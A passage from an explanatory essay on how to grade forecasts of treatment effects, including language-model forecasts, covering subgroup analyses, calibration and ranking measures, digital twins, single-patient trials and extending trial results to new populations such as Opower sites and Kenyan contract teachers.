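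| | Comparison group | Treatment group | Average distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.50 | 0.53 | | 0.03 |
| Model A | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Model A has a much better distance score but predicts that the treatment has no effect. Model B is off by 0.10 on every answer but predicts the effect exactly. The improvement from training is therefore encouraging for survey simulation, but evaluators would still need to score the differences between conditions.

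The same problem affects the most impressive result. Kolluri and colleagues also trained a smaller model, LLaMA3-8B, on some conditions of an experiment and tested it on the others. The distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. They suggest that the model understands how a treatment shifts answers once it knows where the answers start. But if most treatments shift answers only slightly, a model could score almost as well by copying answers from the conditions it had seen. Comparing the model with that copying rule would show how much it had learned about the treatments. Copying helps less when the model has to predict new outcomes instead of new conditions, and in that test the distance fell by only 49%.

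### Knowledge of people, or small and predictable effects?

The errors in Vivalt's study look small because the effects are small. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, but using the other papers' mean as the prediction gave a median error of only 0.082 SD. If nearly every treatment had no effect, a model that always predicted almost no effect would have tiny errors but provide no useful information.

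However, small effects cannot explain why the models beat a forecast of zero by so much. Four of Vivalt's papers first appeared in January, and the average errors on those four can be calculated from the published averages. Always predicting zero had a mean squared error of 0.0856 on all 36 papers and 0.0541 on the 32 released from February onwards, so its error on the January papers averaged (36 × 0.0856 − 32 × 0.0541)/4 ≈ 0.34, equivalent to a typical effect of almost 0.6 SD. The same calculation gives an error of about 0.028 for GPT-5.5 and 0.041 for GPT-5.1, so both models evidently predicted large effects in these papers and were roughly right.

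It is still unclear what knowledge the models' predictions relied on. One of the four papers studied supervised Khan Academy lessons in Indian schools. If some of the questions about it concerned how much pupils used the platform, a large effect would have been easy to predict. Predicting that a year of lessons has a larger effect than a text message requires some knowledge about people, but most adults have that knowledge.

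Much of a model's score can also come from predicting effects of the usual size. Shao and colleagues removed most of the squared error in GPT-4's simulated effects by rescaling them all by a single factor. A newer model could therefore look far better than GPT-4 just by having learned that experiments usually produce modest effects. But rescaling helps only because GPT-4's forecasts already distinguished larger effects from smaller ones, so predicting small effects for every experiment is not enough either.

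The evidence best supports a position between the two explanations. The models can predict which kinds of treatment affect which kinds of outcome, and by roughly how much. They have been less able to predict which of several similar treatments will work best, and the megastudies suggest that experts find this difficult too. The broader predictions may be enough for a government deciding whether to pay for tutoring or text messages, but they aren't enough for one choosing the wording of the messages.

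Vivalt's benchmarks do not include an intervention-blind baseline like Koyun's, so nobody knows how much of the models' skill in economics depends on knowing the treatment. Such a baseline would be harder to build in economics, because a plan for a tutoring experiment mentions tutoring throughout, and the outcomes it lists often reveal the treatment.

Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that "only modestly overturns priors". The suggested response is to concentrate experiments on subjects where the forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy. This would miss the cases in which a model is confident and wrong. A few papers account for much of the total error in Vivalt's study. Removing one of them reduces Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.018, so that paper contributed about a fifth of the total. Experiments like that are among the most valuable to run,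 but a forecast can identify them in advance only if its interval is wide enough to show the uncertainty.

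## Grading answers about subgroups and individuals

Most of the forecasts researchers have graded are about the average effect across everyone in a trial. But a doctor deciding whether to give the knee tablet to a 70-year-old woman would rather know how it affects older women, or this patient in particular.

### Why subgroup results are so imprecise

Take a trial in which half the patients are women and the overall estimate has a standard error of s. The estimate for women uses half as many people, so its standard error is √2 × s, and so is the one for men. The two estimates come from different people, which means that their squared standard errors add:

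standard error of the difference = √(2s² + 2s²) = 2s

With 400 patients per arm, the knee-tablet trial had a standard error of 0.071 SD and an 81% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. If the effect is really 0.3 SD in women and 0.1 SD in men, the difference between them is also 0.2 SD, but the trial has only a 29% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 81% would take 3,200 patients, four times the original 800. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD with the same probability would take 16 times the original number. Unequal groups make a difference harder to detect. If only a fifth of the patients are women, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 times that of the overall effect.

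Grading the forecasts for women and men separately may not show whether a model can predict how the effect differs between them, because a model that forecasts 0.2 SD for both would do reasonably well on each. It is better to grade the forecast difference, but the 800-patient trial estimates that difference with a squared standard error of 0.02. If true differences between women and men vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.1 SD, their variance is 0.01, and the noise ceiling is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or one third.

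Language models may also overstate the differences between subgroups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Those are differences in opinion, but a simulated trial could easily exaggerate differences in treatment effects too.

### Aspirin and star signs

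Small subgroups also produce striking results by chance. The Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2) randomized about 17,000 people with a suspected heart attack to a month of aspirin or placebo. Aspirin clearly saved lives. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes the results when the researchers divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be.

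| Star sign | Deaths within a month, aspirin | Deaths within a month, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis but appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns. The researchers had looked at the results for all 12 star signs before combining the two least promising ones.

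This can easily happen by chance. The overall benefit was 2.45 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.47. Each sign has about a twelfth of the patients, so its standard error is √12 times as large, or about 1.6 points. Even if aspirin works equally well for every sign, each one has a 6.6% chance of showing no benefit, and there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 12 will.

A 1978 trial tested aspirin in 585 people, 179 of them women, who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Its subgroup analysis wrongly suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* reports that the FDA then approved this use of aspirin for men only, and did not include women until 1998. A language model trained on medical writing from those years could have learned the same mistake.

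Subgroup analyses are common. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) reports that 40% of 189 trials in leading economics journals gave results for at least one subgroup. Recording forecasts in advance helps because the evaluator must then grade every subgroup in the question set, not only those that turned out to be interesting. Peto would take a single subgroup analysis somewhat more seriously if the trial's plan included it and a prediction of the direction of the difference, but he warns that a list of several can still give badly wrong answers.

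For most subgroups, Peto recommends assuming that the treatment reduces risk by roughly the same proportion as in the whole trial. Aspirin cut deaths in ISIS-2 by about a fifth. If the same proportion applied to each subgroup, aspirin would save 4 in 100 patients whose risk of dying is 20%, but only 1 in 100 of those whose risk is 5%. This assumption is a good baseline for subgroup forecasts. A model may correctly predict a larger benefit for sicker patients only because it can predict who is likely to die, which is useful but is little evidence that it can predict the effect of aspirin.

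### Sorting participants by predicted effect

A model can also combine many characteristics into a personalized prediction, such as a 12-point gain for a 58-year-old smoker with mild disease. Hardly anyone else in the trial will have the same record, so the evaluator groups people by the prediction itself:

1. Record the predicted effect for every participant before seeing any outcomes, using only information from before treatment.
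2. Sort the participants by predicted effect and cut the list into equal bands.
3. Within each band, subtract the comparison group's average outcome from the treatment group's.

Chernozhukov and colleagues call the results sorted group average treatment effects. Each comparison is as fair as the trial, because treatment is still random within a band. In this invented trial, 4,000 patients take a drug or a placebo, and each band has 500 patients on the drug and 500 on the placebo.

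| Band | Average predicted gain (points) | Recovered with drug | Recovered with placebo | Observed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | 20 | 62% | 48% | 14 |
| Second | 12 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Third | 6 | 57% | 50% | 7 |
| Lowest predictions | −2 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| All patients | 9 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 8 |

The top band gained 13 points more than the bottom one, with a standard error of about 4.4, so the model has found real differences in treatment effect. But its predictions are too spread out, because it predicted a gap of 22 points. In a less successful test, the observed gains might not fall from each band to the next. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) gives standard errors that do not depend on this ordering.

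The calibration slope puts a number on this:

slope = covariance of predicted and true effects / variance of predicted effects

Here the true effects are the conditional average treatment effects, which the evaluator estimates from the trial. If the predictions were perfect, a line fitted to the true effects against the predicted effects would have a slope of 1. Fitting the line through the four bands gives a slope of 0.58 (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.97), so the evaluator should shrink the predictions towards their average by about 40%. Chernozhukov and colleagues fit the line to individual participants instead of bands, which uses more of the data.

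A slope of zero means either that the predictions are noise or that the treatment works equally well for everyone, so there were no differences to predict. A slope of 1 doesn't prove that the model is good. A model that predicts a gain of 10 points for every woman and 6 for every man will have a slope of 1 if those averages are right, even if age matters far more than sex.

If the model was trained on the same trial, the evaluator must test it on patients left out of the training. Chernozhukov and colleagues split the data at random many times and report the median result, because an analyst who makes only one split might be tempted to search for a favourable one. The evaluator doesn't need to split the data when testing a general-purpose language model that has never seen the trial.

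### Grading only the order

A clinic with a limited supply of a drug may care only about which patients to treat first. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, propose a family of measures, abbreviated to RATE, that use only the order of the predictions. They start from the extra benefit of treating the top-ranked share u of patients:

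extra benefit at u = average effect among the top share u − average effect among everyone

In the table above, the top quarter gained 14 points, which is 6 more than the average of 8. The top half gained 12, or 4 more than average, and the top three quarters gained about 10.3, or 2.3 more. Treating everyone gives the average gain, so the difference is 0.

One RATE measure, AUTOC, averages the extra benefit over all values of u. With only four bands, the average is (6 + 4 + 2.3 + 0)/4 ≈ 3.1 points, though a real calculation would use every patient's rank. Another, the Qini coefficient, multiplies each extra benefit by u before averaging, which gives about 1.3. AUTOC therefore gives more weight to the patients at the top of the list. It is better at detecting a treatment that greatly helps a few people, while the Qini coefficient is better when the benefit is widespread. A random order scores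 zero on average under either measure.

Like correlation, these scores don't detect errors of scale, so a clinic that also wants to know whether the drug is worth its side effects needs the calibration slope.

### Results from medicine and advertising

Yadlowsky and colleagues applied the AUTOC to two trials, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, which compared intensive treatment of high blood pressure with standard treatment. They tested five ways of ranking patients, three by risk of heart disease and two by the predicted effect of treatment. Methods that needed training were trained on one trial and tested on the other. None of the ten scores across the two trials differed significantly from zero, even though the trials had thousands of participants. Other researchers had reported that effects varied between patients in these trials, but correspondence with them revealed problems that would tend to invalidate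 some of those findings.

An advertising experiment by the company Criteo gave a clearer result. In a test sample of 320,000 people, adverts raised the share who visited a website from 3.8% to 4.9%. Ranking people by how likely they were to visit without the advert did better than a random order, and ranking them by the advert's predicted effect gave an AUTOC 25% higher still. This advantage appeared only in roughly the top tenth of the list, and the Qini coefficients of the two rankings did not differ significantly.

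*Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 statistical methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, which together had about 40,000 patients. One of its measures pairs a treated patient with an untreated patient who has the same predicted effect, and uses the difference between their outcomes as a rough sign of benefit or harm. The score is the share of comparisons between pairs that the method puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

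One method scored 0.972 on the patients used to train it and 0.491 on other patients from the same trial. All 17 methods scored between 0.491 and 0.524 on patients not used in training. A second measure compares the average error of the predicted effects across bands with the average error from using the trial's overall effect for every band. In the invented table, the predictions miss by 3 points on average and the overall effect misses by 4, so the score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. On patients not used in training, 14 of the 16 methods with a score on this measure scored below zero, so assuming the same benefit for everyone would have been more accurate.

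Aspirin's effect may hardly vary between stroke patients. Chen and colleagues cite some evidence that it does, but their simulations show that methods like the 17 tested fail when the recorded patient characteristics have little to do with the effect. All 17 had to learn from the trial data alone. A language model could also draw on what it has read about how aspirin works, which might help, but these tests did not include one.

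### A transformed outcome

Bands are awkward for comparing two models, because each model sorts the patients differently. A simple transformation gives every patient a number against which the evaluator can score any model. Let T be 1 for a patient who gets the treatment and 0 for one who does not, let p be the probability of getting it, and let Y be the patient's outcome. The transformed outcome is

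Y* = Y × (T − p) / (p(1 − p))

This equals Y/p for a treated patient and −Y/(1 − p) for an untreated one. Among patients with characteristics x, a share p get the treatment, so the average of Y* is

p × E[Y(1) | x]/p − (1 − p) × E[Y(0) | x]/(1 − p) = E[Y(1) | x] − E[Y(0) | x]

The right-hand side is the conditional average treatment effect, τ(x). The calculation depends on random assignment, which ensures that treated patients with characteristics x have the same average Y(1) as all patients with those characteristics.

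For one patient, the number is almost meaningless. In a trial that treats half its patients, Y* is 2 for a treated patient who recovers, −2 for an untreated patient who recovers and 0 for anyone else, although no individual effect on recovery can be larger than 1. The transformed outcome is useful only in averages. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, show that if a model predicts an effect of g(x), then

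average of (Y* − g(x))² = average of (τ(x) − g(x))² + average of (Y* − τ(x))²

The last term does not depend on the model's prediction, so it is the same for every model. The model with the lower expected score therefore has the lower error in predicting conditional effects, even if nobody knows how large that error is.

For example, suppose half the patients are older and half are younger. Among the older patients, 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among the younger patients, 50% recover with or without it.

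| | Effect in older patients | Effect in younger patients | Squared error against τ(x) | Expected score against Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.20 | 0 | | |
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.9825 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 1.9900 |

The scores differ by 0.0075, which is exactly the difference between the squared errors. But almost all of each score is noise, and by the sample-size formula for comparing two forecasters, it takes about 2,800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

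Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that the plain transformed outcome can be very imprecise, so they adjust for a prediction of each patient's outcome. Evaluators can do this by subtracting the prediction from Y before the transformation. As long as the prediction uses only information from before treatment, this doesn't change the average of Y*, because T − p averages zero. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from every outcome makes Y* equal to 1 or −1 and halves the number of patients needed, to about 1,400.

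Gao and colleagues propose using the transformed outcome to compare a language model with an ordinary algorithm trained on trial data. They would describe a person to the model, such as a 37-year-old married engineer in Tennessee, and ask how free health insurance would change the person's number of doctor visits. The model's "equivalent sample size" is the number of participants whose data the algorithm needs to predict effects as well as the model does. So far they have applied this measure only to predictions of outcomes, not effects. GPT-4 predicted home ownership as well as an algorithm trained on at least 590 people, but they could not show that it predicted smoking better than an algorithm trained on one person.

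### What trial data cannot settle

The scores above measure how accurately a model predicts average effects among people who share recorded characteristics. The error against individual effects also depends on how much people with the same record differ in their response, which ordinary trials don't measure. In the last example, Model A's squared error against the patients' individual effects could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.98. Model B's is 0.0075 higher wherever Model A's falls in that range, so the evaluator can tell that Model A is better without knowing whether either model predicts individual effects well.

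Two models can also predict the same conditional averages but differ on whom the drug helps, as with the two drugs that both raised recovery from 50% to 60%. If one model predicts that the drug helps 20% of the older patients and harms none, and the other predicts that it helps 60% and harms 40%, they earn the same expected score.

Suppose instead that a model predicts which patients the drug will help. The evaluator can treat the label "will be helped" as one more characteristic and compare treated with untreated patients who have it. If the label were right for all of them, everyone who got the drug would recover and no one who went without it would. If 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it, at most 60% can have been helped, so the label is wrong for at least 40% and could be wrong for as many as 80%. Trial data can therefore show that a set of labels is bad, but can't identify every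 patient who was wrongly labelled.

Progress on such disagreements usually requires a new measurement. If a blood test taken before treatment identifies a group of older patients in whom the drug lowers the recovery rate, then a model's prediction that the drug harms nobody is wrong.

Simulated people can be observed both with and without a treatment. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as an advantage. It has a GPT model answer questions as a simulated survey respondent, with and without information about the economy in the prompt, and treats the difference between the two answers as that respondent's individual treatment effect. But a real person with the same characteristics might not change their answer by the same amount, and no trial can check this one person at a time.

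### Predicting outcomes instead of effects

A trial records one outcome for each person, so an evaluator can grade a prediction of that outcome. If a model predicts that a patient on the knee tablet will rate their pain at 40 after 12 weeks and the patient rates it at 42, the error is 2 points. But the model has predicted only the patient's pain with the tablet, not their pain without it.

A model can predict outcomes well while ignoring the treatment. If pain scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and a tablet lowers everyone's pain by 5 points, knowing who took the tablet removes only about 1% of the squared error in predicting the scores. Most of the accuracy comes from knowing how much pain each patient had at the start.

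Some medical companies offer "digital twins" of trial participants, which are predictions of how each person would fare in the comparison group. The evaluator can check these predictions against the outcomes of people who were in that group. For a treated patient, the difference between the actual outcome and the twin's combines the drug's effect with the twin's prediction error. If the twin's predicted pain is 55 and the treated patient reports 40, the difference is 15 points. If predictions for placebo patients are typically off by 20 points, that whole difference could be prediction error.

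Errors of this kind average out across the two groups, so twins can still make a trial more precise without biasing its estimate. The researchers subtract each person's predicted outcome from their actual outcome, then compare the average difference in each group. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, a well-fitted adjustment removes a quarter of the variance, and the trial needs about a quarter fewer patients. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a method in which language models predict each participant's outcomes from their records, including written text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a similar method and finds that a model's general knowledge can make such predictions informative. In both cases, the estimate of the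 effect still comes from the trial.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of survey respondents' digital twins. The researchers made a twin of each of 1,784 Americans by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person's answers with their twin's. The table shows accuracy, which is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, and the correlation across people between their answers and their twins', averaged over the outcomes.

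| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% reached by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers reach 63%. The 500 answers helped the model tell people apart, but the correlation was weak, at 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the model or its settings raised the correlation to 0.23 at best. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

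Peng and colleagues point out that accuracy about individuals is different from accuracy about average treatment effects, and the two were only weakly related in the climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated. Across countries, the rank correlation between errors in individual answers and errors in treatment effects was 0.10. For the GPT model, three countries were among both the ten with the most accurate answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, compared with between one and two expected by chance. Different prompts produced the most accurate answers and the most accurate effects. The best prompt for effects asked the model to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, and it improved the effect estimates in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

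### Trials on one person

For some treatments, the same person can try both options more than once. In a crossover trial, each participant takes the tablet for one period and the placebo for another, in random order. A single-patient (N-of-1) trial repeats the switch many times with one person.

Suppose Maria has chronic knee pain and takes part in such a trial for 12 weeks. The weeks are grouped into six pairs, and a coin toss decides which week of each pair she takes the tablet and which week she takes the placebo. Neither she nor her doctor knows which week is which. The differences in her pain score, tablet week minus placebo week, are −12, −3, −8, +2, −9 and −6 points. Their mean is −6, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to −1. If a model had forecast an effect of −5 for Maria before the trial began, the evaluator could grade that forecast with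 the same methods as for any other trial.

Even so, nobody has observed Maria's pain both with and without the tablet in the same week. The trial estimates the tablet's average effect on her over the 12 weeks. That estimate applies to her in general only if the conditions Holland needed for the light switch hold.

First, the treatment must wear off before the next period. If the tablet lowers her pain by 8 points and half of that lasts into the following week, a placebo week after a tablet week will make the tablet look only half as good as it is. Researchers usually prevent this by leaving a gap between periods, but they have to know how long the drug lasts. Second, the effect must stay much the same. Random ordering prevents a steady improvement in her knee from favouring either treatment on average. But if the tablet works only during flare-ups, the 12-week average is a poor guide to its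 effect in a calm week or a bad one. Third, the condition must come back when treatment stops. Such a trial cannot test an operation, a cure, a year of schooling or a drug meant to prevent death.

Repeated switching also shows how much effects differ between people, which an ordinary trial cannot. A crossover trial in which each person switches once gives one difference per person, which mixes the tablet's effect on that person with ordinary ups and downs in pain. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, ups and downs could account for all of it, and the tablet could work equally well for everyone. If repeated switches show that ups and downs alone would produce a standard deviation of 8 points, the individual effects must vary with a standard deviation of √(100 − 64) = 6 points. With an average gain of 5 points and a roughly normal spread of effects, the tablet would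 make the pain worse for about one patient in five.

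## Grading predictions for a different population

The average effect in a trial depends on who took part. Suppose a weekly exercise class lowers knee pain by 10 points in patients under 65 and by 2 points in older patients. If 80% of a trial's participants are under 65, the average reduction in the trial will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points, apart from chance error. A health service with only 30% of its patients under 65 would get 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points from the same class. An evaluator who grades AI forecasts for the health service against the trial result will mark a correct forecast of 4.4 points as wrong by 4 points, and will give full marks to a system that answers 8.4 for every population.

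Trial participants often differ from the people a decision is about. In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) describe three stages of selection. Researchers set the entry criteria, they invite some of the people who meet them, and some of those people agree. Extending a result to others who meet the criteria is called generalizability. It is called transportability if the target population includes people who could not have joined the trial.

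### Reweighting a trial

The calculation for the health service works for any set of recorded characteristics x:

effect in the target population = Σₓ (share of the target population with characteristics x) × (effect among trial participants with characteristics x)

The trial can estimate the second factor, a conditional average treatment effect. The first factor comes from a survey or patient records, so nobody in the target population needs to have taken the class.

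Researchers can get the same answer by weighting each participant by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the trial.

| Age group | Share of trial | Share of health service | Weight | Reduction in pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 10 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 2 |

With a dozen characteristics, hardly any participants match on all of them, so researchers estimate the weights with a statistical model. They pool the participants with a sample from the target population and estimate the probability p(x) that someone with characteristics x is a participant. Each participant's weight is proportional to (1 − p(x))/p(x). Alternatively, researchers can model how outcomes depend on the characteristics and average the model's predictions over the target population. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches and work if either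 model is right. In 2010, Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart applied weights of this kind to an HIV drug trial.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on the few participants who resemble the target population. Suppose the trial has 1,000 patients, half of them offered the class, and pain scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 1.6 points for the trial's own average and 2.5 points for the reweighted one, about what a trial of 390 patients would give. An evaluator who grades a forecast against the reweighted figure should therefore correct for noise by subtracting about 6.4, the square of the reweighted standard error before rounding, from the squared error. Subtracting about 2.5, the square of the published standard error, would leave most of the noise in the score.

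### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Reweighting relies on two assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee. The first is that the recorded characteristics include everything that both changes the effect and differs between the two populations. Dahabreh and colleagues call their version of this assumption "strong and untestable". The second is that every type of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial.

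Reweighting by age alone can give the wrong average if patients in the same age group differ between the trial and the health service in ways that change the effect. Suppose the class lowers pain by 4 points in older patients who can walk unaided and does nothing for those who can't. Half of the older trial participants can walk unaided, so their average reduction is 2 points. Only a quarter of the health service's older patients can, so their average is 1 point. The other 30% of its patients are younger and average a 10-point reduction, so the true average for all its patients is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 points. Reweighting by age alone gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

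Researchers often have trial data on such a characteristic but no figures for the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes methods for this case, which amount to trying a range of plausible values. If the share of the health service's older patients who can walk unaided could be anything from none to all, the effect lies between 3.0 and 5.8 points. An evaluator could then reject a forecast of 8.4 but could not choose between forecasts of 3.7 and 4.4.

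The second assumption fails if the trial excluded everyone over 80. The trial then did not measure one of the effects in the formula, and researchers can only guess it from younger patients. If people over 80 make up a third of the health service's patients, a guess that is 6 points too high raises the final answer by 2 points. Dahabreh and colleagues note that a result can still extend to people the trial excluded if the reason for excluding them is unrelated to the outcome. For example, a trial may have recruited in only one region for convenience.

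Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) give a more general method in *External Validity*. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations may differ. A set of rules, which assumes the diagram is correct, then determines whether the trial's result can be carried over and, if so, what else the researchers must measure in each population.

Because a reweighted result depends on these assumptions, it helps to ask the AI system to predict the effect in each age group as well as for the health service as a whole. The evaluator can then grade the group predictions directly against the trial results and check whether the system's prediction for the health service follows from them and the service's age mix.

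### How much effects vary between places

The difference in population matters because a programme's effects can vary a great deal from place to place. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020) found such variation in 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, such as cash transfers to poor families. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Vivalt, reported that a typical result differs from the average of earlier similar studies by almost 100%. If past studies of an education programme found an average gain of 10 points, the next result would be about as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 20 as inside it.

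Vivalt was reluctant to reduce the findings to a single number like this and prefers τ², the variance of the true effects between studies, excluding chance error. Suppose a type of programme has an average effect of 0.10 SD and τ is also 0.10 SD. If the true effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.10 and 0.30 SD. Further studies would estimate the average more precisely but would not narrow that range.

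Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size, and accounting for such features appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. In *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, an online discussion of the interview, Vivalt points out that the amount left unexplained depends on the model used. An AI system that understood why a programme works better in some places than others would leave less variation unexplained than a simple average does.

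### Early sites and later ones

A programme may work unusually well in the places that test it first. Allcott (2015) studied this in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, using the example of Opower, a company that mails households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 American electricity utilities had run 111 randomized trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households.

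Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101. Allcott predicted the percentage of electricity saved, because effects varied less between sites in percentages than in kilowatt-hours. The predictions adjusted for differences in characteristics such as electric heating, house size and electricity use compared with neighbours.

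| Method | Predicted saving | Actual saving at later sites |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the average of the first ten sites | about 1.7% | 1.26% |
| Reweight the first ten sites | 1.67% | 1.26% |
| Adjust with a linear model | 1.92% | 1.26% |

All three methods overestimated the savings, and the linear adjustment did worse than copying the early result. More of the later households had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings in the early trials, so the adjustment raised the prediction even though the later savings were smaller. Allcott also made a separate prediction for each later site. Of the 101 predictions, 77 differed significantly from the actual effect, and the predictions were not correlated with the results.

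The main problem was that the utilities that joined first differed from those that joined later. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to buy the programme, and their customers responded more to it. Many utilities also started with heavy users, who had more to save, and added other households later. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and had smaller effects. Adjusting for these differences with household records from the first ten sites could not fully correct the problem.

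A language model could easily make the same mistake. Press reports based on the early trials said that Opower consistently saved around 2%, and a model that had read them might forecast 2% for every new site.

Medicine has a similar problem. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Only surgeons and hospitals with experience and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Allcott cites a study that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. A forecast for an ordinary hospital should have been less favourable than the trials' results.

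### The same contract from two employers

Even in the same population, an effect can depend on who delivers the treatment. *Scaling Up What Works* (Kimenyi, Mwabu and Ng'ang'a, 2013) notes that in earlier trials run by charities in western Kenya and parts of India, extra teachers on short-term contracts had raised test scores. The Kenyan government then planned to hire such teachers across the country. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the idea in 192 public primary schools across all eight provinces. The researchers randomly assigned 64 schools to a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision, 64 to one managed by the government and 64 to no extra teacher.

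World Vision's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 SD. The government's teachers, on identical contracts, had a significantly smaller effect that was indistinguishable from zero. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of the gap. Schools in the government group received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay, but only late pay was significantly related to smaller gains in test scores.

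Bold and colleagues also offer a political explanation. The trial began in June 2010, and in October the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. A contract teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about having the contract renewed. The evidence for this explanation is more tentative than the test results.

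Reweighting pupils could not have predicted the government's result from World Vision's, because random assignment had already made the two sets of schools comparable. The treatment differed between the two employers despite having the same written description, so a question about contract teachers has to specify the employer. An evaluator could also ask for a prediction of the difference between the two employers' effects and grade it against this trial, which randomized the employer too.

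The trial also varied pay and management. The largest gains, about 0.4 SD, came where teachers earned the higher salary and parents' committees were trained to oversee them, though few schools had that combination. The government did not adopt the most effective features in its national programme. Even a perfect forecast for the best version of a policy may be of little help in predicting the effect of the version a government introduces.

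### Deaton and Cartwright's objection

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that findings like these undermine the privileged position of randomized trials. They write that "any special status for RCTs is unwarranted", in a passage quoted in Pearl's *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), and that the best method depends on the question and on what is already known. Trials are attractive because researchers can estimate an effect without knowing how the treatment works or what else affects the outcome, but they need that knowledge to use the result elsewhere. For example, paying parents to take their children to a clinic can't improve health where there is no working clinic, and researchers who run the trial only where clinics work well won't learn from it that the effect depends on them. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that the benefit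 of randomizing "vanishes" once researchers apply a result in a new context.

Pearl welcomes the challenge to trials but rejects this conclusion. Random assignment deals with the reasons people choose a treatment, which researchers may know nothing about. Reweighting deals with the reasons people end up in a trial, and Pearl considers assumptions about these easier to defend because researchers partly control them through recruitment. Pearl also cites mathematical proofs that the diagram method is complete, meaning that if it cannot carry a result over under a given set of assumptions, no other method can.

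Other replies to Deaton and Cartwright mostly defend trials on different grounds. In *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, Senn (2018) criticizes what they say about a trial's accuracy for its own participants, but much prefers their discussion of generalizing. In *Comments On*, Imbens (2018) is more optimistic about experiments and credits them with making empirical economics much more credible.

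The Opower trials support both sides. Allcott had ten large experiments and good household data, and the adjustments still failed, as Deaton and Cartwright would expect. Pearl's point about recruitment applies less well to these trials, since Opower would work with any utility willing to pay and the utilities largely selected themselves. A proof of completeness shows which assumptions are needed, but not whether they are true of American utilities. On the other hand, Allcott found that trial results from other sites predicted a site's effect better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself, so randomizing still had a benefit, though a smaller one.

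### Forecasting a site that was left out

A trial run at many sites can test directly whether a forecaster knows how an effect changes from place to place:

1. Leave out one site, and give the forecaster the results from the others along with a description of the missing site.
2. Record the forecast for the missing site.
3. Repeat for every site.
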